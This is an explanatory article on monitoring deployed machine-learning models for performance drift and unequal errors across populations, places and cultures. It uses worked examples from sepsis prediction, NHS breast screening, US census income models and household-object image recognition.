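# Monitoring Deployed Machine-Learning Models Across Populations, Places and Cultures

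## What monitoring a deployed model means

A machine-learning model is a computer program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may soon fall ill, tax offices use them to estimate house values, and online platforms use them to decide which posts to remove. Deploying a model means using it on real cases, and monitoring is the measurement that follows. Organisations need monitoring because the people a model is used on are rarely quite like the people in the records it was built from. The model may then make more mistakes, and the extra mistakes may affect some groups more than others.

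Even in medicine, monitoring is not routine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### A screening model and 1,000 patients

A hospital might use a model to flag patients for follow-up because they may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's developers start with training data, which here are the records of past patients. Each record holds inputs, such as age, temperature and blood results, and a label, which records whether the patient developed sepsis. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels reasonably well. The model can then take a new patient's inputs and produce a score, here a probability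 such as 0.08. The hospital chooses a decision threshold, say 0.10, and staff follow up every patient whose score reaches it.

Suppose the hospital runs the model on 1,000 patients and later learns what happened to all of them. The numbers below are invented but not far from what real sepsis models produce. The last column is the sum of the patients' scores, which is the number of cases the model predicted.

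| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total | Cases predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 | 15 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 40 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags: 30 / 50 = 60%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model leaves alone: 855 / 950 = 90%.
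- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that turn out to be right: 30 / 125 = 24%.
- Calibration is the agreement between the scores and what actually happens. A rough check divides observed cases by predicted ones: 50 / 40 = 1.25, so sepsis was a quarter more common than the scores implied.
- Risk, in the statistician's sense, is the average loss per case. If every wrong decision costs 1, it is (20 + 95) / 1,000 = 0.115.

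That last figure counts every error equally. By that measure, a model that flagged nobody would look better, with a risk of 0.05, because it would make only 50 mistakes, even though it would miss every case. If a missed case counts ten times as much as a needless examination, the screening model's risk becomes (20 × 10 + 95) / 1,000 = 0.295, against 0.5 for flagging nobody. Somebody has to choose these weights, because the data can't determine how bad each kind of error is.

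The low positive predictive value also mostly reflects how few patients have the condition, rather than a fault in the model. When a condition is rare, even a small false-alarm rate among the many healthy patients can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 12 correct flags and 98 false ones, a positive predictive value of 11%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports on a model that ranked patients well, with an area under the curve of 0.86. This means that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has an 86% chance of scoring higher than one who does not (random guessing would give 50%). Yet only 14.5% of its alerts were true when the researchers counted by hospital stay, and about 4% when they counted every score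 separately. A hospital that switches from the first method to the second will see the positive predictive value fall sharply even if the model performs as well as before.

A model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. A sepsis model for primary care, described in *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* (2022), had an area under the curve of 0.80 to 0.84, depending on the version, among 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, but there were 1.4 to 1.5 times as many cases as it predicted.

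### What counts as monitoring

In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, that takes place once a system is at least partly in operation. The measurement has to concern the system itself and whatever directly interacts with it, so the definition excludes counting how many firms adopt AI or tracking its effect on the economy.

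AI 800-4 focuses on generative AI, which produces text or images, but says its concepts also apply to other machine learning. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a literature review that was expanded from 23 papers to 87, with the findings sorted by theme. It describes what practitioners and researchers find difficult about monitoring and does not test any monitoring method.

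The sorting produced six categories: functionality (does the system still work as intended?), operational (is the service steady?), human factors (how do people and the system interact?), security, compliance, and large-scale impacts. Errors that fall unevenly on different populations belong mostly to functionality, human factors and large-scale impacts. Functionality covers whether the sepsis scores are still accurate. Workshop statements about who is using a system, such as children or doctors, fell under human factors, and those about whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others fell under large-scale impacts. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected this category.

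Testing before release, unlike monitoring, happens under controlled conditions, on data the developer already has. In cross-validation, a common form, the developer splits the records into ten parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. De Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, class this as internal validation, because every record comes from the same underlying population. It corrects overly optimistic estimates of the model's performance in that population, but gives no information about its performance in others.

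The line between monitoring and an audit is harder to draw, and Rao and colleagues list it as an open question. One workable distinction is that an audit assesses a model over one stated period, while monitoring keeps measuring as new cases arrive. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of an audit. The researchers studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the US company Epic Systems and used in 731 hospitals by the company's count. They compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found that performance followed each group's underlying rate of sepsis, with no major departures. But their data from Emory Healthcare in Georgia cover only August and September 2024, so the audit could not have detected a gap between groups that opened there that winter.

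### Time, place and use

A model can face new conditions because time passes, because people move it to another place or community, or because they put it to another use, and these changes often happen together. De Hond and colleagues describe a test for each kind of change. Temporal validation uses later data from the original site, geographical validation uses data from a new site, and domain validation uses data from a new clinical context, such as children instead of adults or a nursing home instead of a hospital.

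A model goes wrong over time only if something drifts, but it can be wrong for a new place or use from the first day. The sepsis model shows how large the differences between places can be. Wong and colleagues gathered 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, starting immediately after each one switched the model on. Every site had already tuned the model on its own past patients. Even so, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory. With these separate thresholds, specificity ranged from 0.83 to 0.96 and positive predictive value from 0.13 to 0.26. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than the 40% of cases it missed with its own.

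Part of the explanation is that the model seems to do better on infections patients already have when they arrive at the emergency department than on those that begin in hospital, and the university hospitals had more of the second kind. Laboratory routine also contributes. Without a blood count, the model gives no reliable score in the first hour, and this affected 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but 10% at Emory. The model can also influence the labels used to judge it, because doctors who see an alert may order more cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help define who counts as a sepsis case. This is less of a worry here because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four sites.

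Moving a model to a new place usually brings larger differences than using it at a later date. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, explain that another hospital is likely to have different patients and also to measure and interpret both inputs and outcomes differently. A model may still rank cases well at the new site even though its threshold no longer works as intended. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023) tested image models, including one for breast screening, with a threshold set where sensitivity equalled specificity on a reference set. On data from other sites the models still ranked images well, but the threshold no longer gave the same sensitivity and specificity. This can happen if, for instance, different equipment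 raises all the scores slightly, which keeps their order but leaves the threshold in the wrong place.

Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) describe a change of use from their own work in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*. They took a model that outlines the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, and applied it to eyes with age-related macular degeneration. The model's developers had trained it on healthy eyes, where it worked very well. In diseased eyes, it wrongly labelled a detachment of tissue as the choroid. Ong and colleagues call such a mismatch "setting drift", but "misfit at launch" is clearer because the harm can occur without anything changing after launch.

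### The reference window and the current window

Most monitoring compares two batches of data: a reference window, which represents normal conditions, and a current window, which holds recent data. Software measures how much they differ and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit. Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring* gives the example of comparing the last 24 hours with the same period one week earlier. It also warns that windows with too little data can set off alarms by chance.

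Dolin and colleagues insist on separating the question of whether the data have changed at all from the question of whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. They write the second condition as M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is performance in the reference period, M₁ is performance now and τ (tau) is the tolerance. If the hospital's sensitivity was 60% and it tolerates a drop of 5 percentage points, the alarm should sound when there is good statistical evidence that sensitivity is below 55%. Patients can get older without the model getting worse, so a change in the data does not establish that performance has fallen. Checking performance directly requires labels, which often arrive late or never.

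As *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) explains, the reference can stay fixed, grow as data come in, or slide forward behind the current window. The choice matters a good deal when change is slow. If the share of patients over 65 falls by one percentage point a month for two years, comparing each month with the one before never shows a drop of more than one point, while comparing it with the first month eventually shows a drop of 24.

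Choosing where to cut the windows is also difficult. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) imagine a quantity whose average climbs steadily from 0 to 10. If the record is cut in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by only about 5, half the true change. Short windows react faster than long ones but are less steady, and there is no sure way to pick the right cut without knowing the process behind the data. They conclude that drift detection is an ill-posed problem, both for this reason and because hardly anyone can verify an alarm in practice. That conclusion may be too strong, since Hinder and colleagues agree that a bad cut can hide a change but point to theoretical work suggesting that such averaging-out is not a problem in practice.

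The reference and current data also have to be sampled the same way. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) planted artificial changes in a 137.5-million-row table from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. One standard test raised an alarm on every stretch of data, changed or not, because the team had sampled the reference and current windows differently and columns resembling ID numbers dominated the result.

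A false alarm of that kind at least gets noticed, but a reference taken from the wrong population can result in no alarm at all. Suppose the screening model has a sensitivity of 60% at the hospital that built it and 45% at a clinic that buys it. If the clinic uses its first month as the reference and sensitivity stays at 45%, monitoring will detect no change. Yet for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model will flag 15 fewer at the clinic than at the original hospital.

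Even a careful buyer may end up comparing a model's live data only with earlier live data. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* distinguishes "skew", a gap between live data and training data, from "drift", a change in live data over time, and offers drift detection for cases where the training data are not available. A clinic that buys a model from a vendor may well lack those data. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests that institutions record a baseline of input data when they accept a model and watch for departures from it. This is a sensible way to catch a new scanner or a changed protocol, but it works as a safeguard only if the institution has first checked the model against local labels, because otherwise any problem present at acceptance becomes part of the baseline.

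Having the training data does not always help. The clinic's patients could match the training records on every input and still need different answers, for example because local doctors define the condition differently. Both windows would then look alike even though the model was wrong.

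## Kinds of distribution shift and the errors they cause

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. For example, a model may be used in a clinic where patients are older, the disease is rarer, or doctors define the disease differently. These differences cause different errors and need different fixes, so it helps to work out which part of the data has changed.

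### Which part of the data changes

Let X stand for a patient's inputs and Y for the correct answer, here whether the patient has sepsis. The joint distribution, P(X, Y), gives the frequency of every combination of the two. There are two equivalent ways to break it up:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

The bar means "given". In the upper line, P(X) is the mix of inputs and P(Y | X) is the chance of each answer for a given input. In the lower line, P(Y) is how common each answer is and P(X | Y) is the mix of inputs for a given answer. If 10% of patients have a fever and 20% of those have sepsis, then 2% of all patients have both. The lower line also gives 2% if 5% of patients have sepsis and 40% of those have a fever.

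*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the lower form suits problems where a model works backwards from effects to causes, as a doctor does from symptoms to disease. It also points out that something has to stay the same between training and use, because otherwise the training data would be of no help. The standard definitions therefore rest on what changes and what doesn't:

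- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. A hospital in a retirement town sees more old patients, but a patient of a given age with given test results runs the same risk there as elsewhere.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Malaria is rarer in the highlands than on the coast, but it causes the same symptoms in both.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes, so the same input needs a different answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. In parts of the South "coke" can mean any soft drink, so a translation that is right in New York may be wrong in Atlanta.
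- Subpopulation shift: the proportions of groups change. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, describe it as training on one mixture of groups and then using the model on a different mixture of the same groups. A crop-yield model might learn mostly from European fields and then serve farmers on every continent.

Covariate shift leaves the right answer for each input unchanged, so it does harm mainly where a model is already inaccurate. Models fit best where they had plenty of training data, and one trained on few patients over 80 may be badly wrong about them. Those errors have little effect on its overall error rate until it is used in a retirement town, where many patients are that old. Even the best possible model can have a higher error rate there if old patients are harder to diagnose.

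More data from the old setting won't help with concept shift, because the old labels are wrong in the new setting. Someone has to collect new labels, and communities may disagree about what those labels should be.

Subpopulation shift overlaps with the other kinds, because a change in the mix of groups usually changes the inputs, the outcomes or both. It can also change a model's overall output substantially without changing how the model treats anyone. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that returns a positive answer for 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group grows from 20% to 70% of the population, the overall rate of positive answers falls from 72% to 52%.

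Motta, Li and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, complain that the terminology for these shifts is not unified, and their own definition of label shift is an example of the problem. They define it as a change in P(Y) while P(Y | X) stays fixed. But if P(Y | X) is fixed, P(Y) can change only because P(X) has changed, which is covariate shift. The distinction matters because a well-calibrated score keeps its meaning after a true covariate shift but not after a label shift, which changes P(Y | X) along with P(Y).

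### The same test at two clinics

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. It moves from a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease to one where 2% do, and the disease looks the same in both places. This is a pure label shift. For 1,000 patients at each clinic, the results are:

| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
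| Correct flags | 80 | 16 |
| False flags | 90 | 98 |
| Flag rate | 17% | 11.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 89.8% |

The model has not changed, but its flags used to be right about half the time and are now right about one time in seven. Accuracy goes up slightly because the test is better at classifying healthy patients, and there are now more of them. A manager who tracked only accuracy would think the move had gone well.

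A clinic that knows its own prevalence can easily correct for the shift. A flag is eight times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it (0.80 / 0.10), so it multiplies the odds of disease by eight. At the first clinic, the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. At the second, they rise from 1:49 to 8:49, or 14%. The same arithmetic can rescale a model's scores without retraining.

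It works only if sensitivity and specificity carry over, and they may not. A clinic with few cases may also see them earlier, when the signs are fainter. If sensitivity at the second clinic were 0.60, the test would miss 8 of the 20 patients instead of 4, but the flag rate would fall only from 11.4% to 11.0%. P(X | Y) would then have changed as well as P(Y), and label shift would no longer adequately describe the change.

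The flag rate can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose prevalence at the first clinic never changed, but the flag rate there fell from 17% to 11.4%. With specificity still at 0.90, sensitivity would have to be 0.24, so the test would be missing 76 of every 100 cases. A harmless fall in prevalence and a disastrous loss of sensitivity can produce the same number on a dashboard. (If prevalence changes in one group but not another, these effects can also open a gap between the groups.)

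### New machines that look like new patients

Instruments can change too, not only people and diseases. Suppose a laboratory replaces its blood analyser and the new one reads 10% higher. The patients are the same, but every recorded value rises, and software that compares inputs will detect what looks like a sicker population.

This changes P(Y | X) as well as P(X), so it is not covariate shift, even though neither the people nor the disease has changed. A recorded value of 110 now comes from a patient who would have scored 100 on the old machine, so the same recorded input carries a different risk. The best check is to run the same samples through both machines. If that isn't possible, the timing may help, since a new analyser affects every group of patients from the day it arrives, while populations tend to change gradually and unevenly.

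In the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two people usually read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the service recalls a woman for further tests if the images look suspicious. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model that might replace the second reader.

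The evaluation began with past mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and compared the model's decisions with 39 months of follow-up. The model caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. Both sensitivities look low because the count includes cancers found only after the screening, some of them three years later. The model caught 91.3% of the cancers found at screening.

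Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team ran the model on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites belonging to two London services, without influencing anyone's care. The thresholds had been tuned on historical data, which Kelly and colleagues put at eight years older than the live data. After about two weeks, it was clear that the thresholds were too low. The model would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

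The team didn't yet know which women had cancer, so it used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy. It raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the model's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. At one service the model's rate fell to 6.7%, against 4.7% for the reader, which just met the target. At the other it was still 10%, also against 4.7%. The threshold had failed, as it had for the other image models used on new equipment, but the model still ranked images as well as it had before the eight-year gap. Its area under the curve was 0.98 in both phases when the team used comparable definitions of cancer.

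One likely cause was a newer machine. In the historical data, the model recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women whose images came from a Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of the 4,692 whose images came from the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kelly and colleagues say the change of machine doubled the recall rate, but these figures show an increase of about 73%. The two machines were also used on different women, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the machine.

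Human readers had also become more specific, especially at one of the services, which changed the standard the model was compared against. Cancer was more common among the women in the later weeks of the live phase than in the earlier ones. Shift in a working hospital probably usually involves instruments, patients and staff all changing at once.

The historical data showed no systematic disparities by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, but the live phase was too small to check whether that was still true. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a firm answer needs roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per group, more than the whole live phase provided.

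### Cases that fit more than one definition

The type of a shift can depend on which variables people choose to record. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) trains a model in West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs, then uses it in Maryland. The researchers deliberately left education out of the inputs, although it affects employment and people in Maryland tend to have more of it.

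In an invented example, 80% of 40-year-olds with a degree and 60% of those without one have jobs in both West Virginia and Maryland. If 20% of 40-year-olds have degrees in West Virginia and 40% in Maryland, the employment rate for the whole age group is 64% in West Virginia and 68% in Maryland. For a model that uses only age, this is a concept shift, because the same age corresponds to a different chance of having a job in each state. Adding education as an input removes the concept shift and leaves a covariate shift. So when a team finds what looks like a concept shift, it should check whether a missing variable could explain it before concluding that the relationship between inputs and outcomes is different in the new place.

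Sometimes the rules differ between places. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained classifiers on Californians to predict who has public health insurance, then tested them in eight states including California. Of the five methods compared, its proposed classifier had the highest F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) in five states, but not in Florida, Georgia or Texas, where public coverage is much less common.

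This is at least partly a concept shift, though it looks like label shift. California expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to cover most poor adults, and those three states did not, so the same person could qualify in Los Angeles but not in Houston. A team that treated the change as label shift might rescale everyone's score downwards, which would wrongly lower the scores of people with disabilities who qualify in Texas as well as in California.

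Often nobody can tell in advance which description fits. For this reason, *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026), which develops methods for carrying statistical estimates from one population to another, stress-tests them on income data from US states. The methods improved on older ones, but their confidence intervals still missed the true value too often in several states, including California, New York and Tennessee.

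### A California income model in other states

The income data come from the American Community Survey, a large compulsory survey by the US Census Bureau. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) turned it into a set of standard prediction tasks, including predicting whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in the others, accuracy could rise or fall, and fairness gaps could widen or narrow. A model that gave positive predictions at equal rates across racial groups in the state where it was trained might not do so elsewhere.

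Shifts over time did less damage than shifts between places. Ding and colleagues also trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell a little, and the gap between racial groups stayed essentially constant. However, those four years included no recession or pandemic, so this was not a hard test.

In 2026, Taturyan and colleagues trained several models for the same task on 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 other states, where White people make up 68% to 95% of residents. The gap in the table is the difference in how often a model predicts a high income for White residents and for everyone else, averaged over the 11 states.

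| Model | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 75.1% | 12.2 |
| Fairness constraint during training | 76.0% | 7.9 |
| Correction of predictions after training | 75.3% | 4.0 |
| STABLE (the method Taturyan and colleagues propose) | 76.4% | 5.2 |
| Shifty (an earlier method built for demographic shift) | 65.1% | 0.6 |

These figures cover only the new states, so they don't show how much accuracy any model lost outside California. They do show that a fairness guarantee can fail in new places. The constrained model had a tolerance of only one percentage point during training, yet its average gap in the other states was nearly eight. Shifty almost closed the gap, but with a large loss of accuracy. Its accuracy of 65.1% was only two percentage points higher than the 63.1% that, according to Ding and colleagues, always guessing the more common answer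 would achieve nationwide.

The differences between the groups are smaller on another measure of fairness, which compares the rate of correct predictions among people who actually earned more than $50,000. The ordinary model's rates differed by 8.1 points. A version of STABLE that targets this measure reduced the difference to 2.2 points, with an accuracy of 76.5%.

STABLE assumes something close to a pure subpopulation shift, in which the share of each group changes but the people within each group stay the same. It is designed to keep the overall rate of high-income predictions steady as the shares change. That rate still varied somewhat from state to state, which Taturyan and colleagues take as a sign that the states don't quite fit the assumption. White Californians and White residents of another state, for example, may differ in their jobs, schooling and local wages.

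### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Image recognition has a longer record of geographic gaps. In 2017 Shankar and colleagues showed that the images in widely used public collections came disproportionately from North America and Europe. In 2019 De Vries and colleagues tested commercial recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, and found that the systems made more mistakes on photographs from poorer homes. The collection now holds 38,479 images from 63 countries, each labeled with the household's income.

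In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of more data, an obvious remedy, by training models at Google DeepMind on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs. With 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion, one model's accuracy at identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The increase did much less to narrow the income gap in object recognition. On a disparity measure where lower is better, the scores for the three model sizes went from 29.9, 29.8 and 33.0 to 29.0, 30.4 and 32.1.

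Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger dataset reduces disparity. Their results for GeoDE, a collection used to compare regions of the world, reasonably support this, since all three models improved. The figures for household income don't clearly show a reduction.

Part of the gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street labels a photograph of a straw mat "bed" and one of a clay pot for keeping food cool "refrigerator". If "bed" means anything people sleep on, the mat is an unusual-looking bed and the problem is covariate shift. But if it means a piece of furniture with a frame, the label is wrong and the model may be right to reject it.

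Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, found such mismatches in an average of 38% of images per topic. They replaced the labels with descriptions of what each object is for, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", and tested CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text. The performance gap between high-income and low-income homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points. The new labels didn't remove the gap, and newer models may respond differently.

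### Why an average can hide a failing group

Overall accuracy weights each group by its size. If a group makes up a share w of cases and its accuracy falls by d points, overall accuracy falls by only w × d points. Suppose 90% of a model's users live in cities, where its accuracy is 80%, and 10% live in the countryside, where it is 60%. Overall accuracy is 78%. If accuracy then rises to 81% in the cities and falls to 51% in the countryside, overall accuracy is still 78%.

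Crasto and Rolf report gaps of this size between continents when classifying land use from satellite images of more than 200 countries. An ordinary model was right 67.1% of the time overall but only 47.6% of the time in its worst region. They explain that ordinary training can produce such gaps because the model may learn too little about regions with few images, or may pick up cues that happen to work in regions with many images but fail elsewhere.

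One of their own models, which also uses each image's location, reached 55.8% accuracy in its worst region and 66.6% overall. That was eight points higher than the other model in the worst region, but half a point lower overall. Anyone choosing between the two by overall accuracy would have picked the model that was less accurate in the worst region.

A change in the mix of users can raise a model's average accuracy even as the model becomes less accurate for every group. For example, a model might have accuracies of 80% and 60% for two groups of equal size, for an average of 70%. If both accuracies fall by two points over a year while the group with the higher accuracy grows to 90% of users, the average rises to 76%. Reporting each group's accuracy together with its share of users would reveal the decline.

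## How cultural assumptions enter labels, categories and targets

Measures such as sensitivity and accuracy compare a model's output with a recorded answer, and someone had to decide what to record. A cultural assumption, as used here, is a choice made in building a model that holds in one community and may fail in another. A team can look for these choices and check whether they still hold among the people the model now serves, without having to settle what a culture is.

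Cultural assumptions enter through the available categories, the people who label the cases, the proxy target (a recorded quantity that stands in for what the model is meant to predict), and the rule for what counts as a good outcome.

### Categories and the people who apply them

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised communities in India. One described the Hijra, an intersex and transgender community whose members may share a housing unit. A model built on the assumption that every household is a family may treat them as fraudsters or miss them.

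The category "user" can also be wrong, because one account may not correspond to one person. Many apps treat a phone number as a person, but women in India often borrow phones, and many people change numbers or use several SIM cards. In door-to-door surveys, the head of the household, typically a man, often answers for the women, and the survey records his answers as theirs. If a team used such data to measure the fairness gap between men and women, some of the data labeled as women's would come from men.

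People who label cases bring their own assumptions. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) describes a post that asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight raters from countries with secular values found it offensive, while all five from countries with more traditional values did. A company that hired only the first eight would label the post harmless and train its model on that label. Monitoring staff later hired from the same countries would probably judge the model's output correct.

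### Medical spending as a stand-in for medical need

A well-known case of a bad proxy target comes from the United States, where health systems use commercial software to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients given the same risk score by one widely used product. The software predicted the cost of care rather than illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care.

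Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the program automatically selected patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile, while those between the 55th and 96th might get in if their doctor supported it. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

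Ordinary monitoring would miss this. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic illness for White patients and $1,500 for Black patients. If the program admits everyone with a predicted annual cost of at least $6,000, White patients qualify with three illnesses, but Black patients need four. If the model predicted every patient's costs exactly, a monitor that compared predicted with actual costs would find no error in either group. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the real product also predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

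The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with measures other than spending, including signs of uncontrolled illness. NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that adding a prediction of the patient's number of chronic illnesses to the target cut the bias by 84%. That count is still a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The general problem probably does. The original article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, cites an industry estimate that organisations apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. Although unequal access to care caused the failure, rather than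 a difference in beliefs, the assumption still fits the definition of a cultural one, because spending is a reasonable measure of need only in a community where equally sick people get equal care.

### What counts as a good outcome

Developers also choose a fairness rule for judging results. One popular rule, equal opportunity, requires a model to select the same share of qualified people from every group. Sambasivan and colleagues trace such rules to American law and philosophy. When they asked about fairness in India, nearly all their interviewees brought up reservations, the constitutional system of quotas for marginalised communities. These quotas can set aside 30% to 80% of places, depending on the policy.

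Suppose a training scheme has 90 places, with 400 qualified applicants from a large group and 50 from a marginalised one.

| | Equal opportunity | 30% reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Places for the large group | 80 | 63 |
| Places for the marginalised group | 10 | 27 |
| Share of qualified applicants admitted, large group | 20% | 16% |
| Share of qualified applicants admitted, marginalised group | 20% | 54% |

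Data cannot determine whether a monitor should test for equal opportunity or for the quota, and the two tests give opposite results here. The first allocation satisfies equal opportunity, but a monitor set to the quota would raise an alarm because the marginalised group gets only 11% of the places. The second meets the quota, but a monitor set to equal opportunity would report a gap of 38 percentage points.

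Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022) suggest in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* that cultures may also differ in how they weigh false alarms against missed cases, and in how much they care about average performance compared with the worst case. The screening hospital made this kind of choice when it counted a missed sepsis case as being as bad as ten needless examinations.

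### The argument that validity does not travel

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, coined the term "portability trap" for the mistake of assuming that a tool designed for one social setting will work in another. Together with the papers by Sambasivan and by Prabhakaran and their colleagues, theirs supports a broader argument:

1. A model is fair only if certain assumptions about its setting are true.
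2. Those assumptions can be true in one place and false in another, even when the task is the same.
3. Labels and categories reflect the judgements of the people who made them, and these judgements vary by culture.
4. Statistical methods that adjust for changed data don't capture all of these differences.
5. So evidence that a model is valid in one setting does not establish that it is valid in another.

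Fairness depends on assumptions, including assumptions about how people will use a system. Selbst and colleagues describe software that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Its makers might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some limit, but judges don't always take the advice. If they override it more often for one group, the guarantee can fail even though the software works as designed.

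The evidence that assumptions fail in new places is good but qualitative. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed experts, in English, and did not measure any model's error rate, so their examples show that a proxy can fail but not how often. Some of the failures also happen within India. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks its owner as the richest person in a rural town, so a model that learned to estimate wealth from motorbikes in one place could be wrong in the other.

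Local data does not necessarily solve the problem either. Police stations in eight Indian states used a Western face-recognition service retrained on photographs of Bollywood and regional film stars. The stars were overwhelmingly fair-skinned, so the photographs did not represent most of the people the police would use the service on.

Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that interpretation varies by culture. They use the term "cultural incongruencies" for failures that occur when the norms built into a system conflict with those of the people using it. They list five harms these failures cause: worse performance for some cultures, categories imposed from outside, gaps in safety filters, violations of local values, and the erasure of a people's history or identity. One of their examples is pedestrian-detection software trained on Western streets, which may fail in cities where people cross the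 road in different places and honking has a different meaning. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, so evidence that interpretation varies by culture has to come from studies of labelling.

Selbst and colleagues are only partly right that statistical methods miss much of what matters by describing a new context merely as a shift in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Concept shift, a change in P(Y | X), does cover some of what matters, such as a word that is an insult in one town and a greeting in the next. But it doesn't cover differences in how judges respond to software. Two courts could have identical defendants who miss hearings at identical rates, and the same software could still produce different disparities because the judges respond to it differently. The notation P(Y | X) also doesn't help in deciding whose answer should count as Y.

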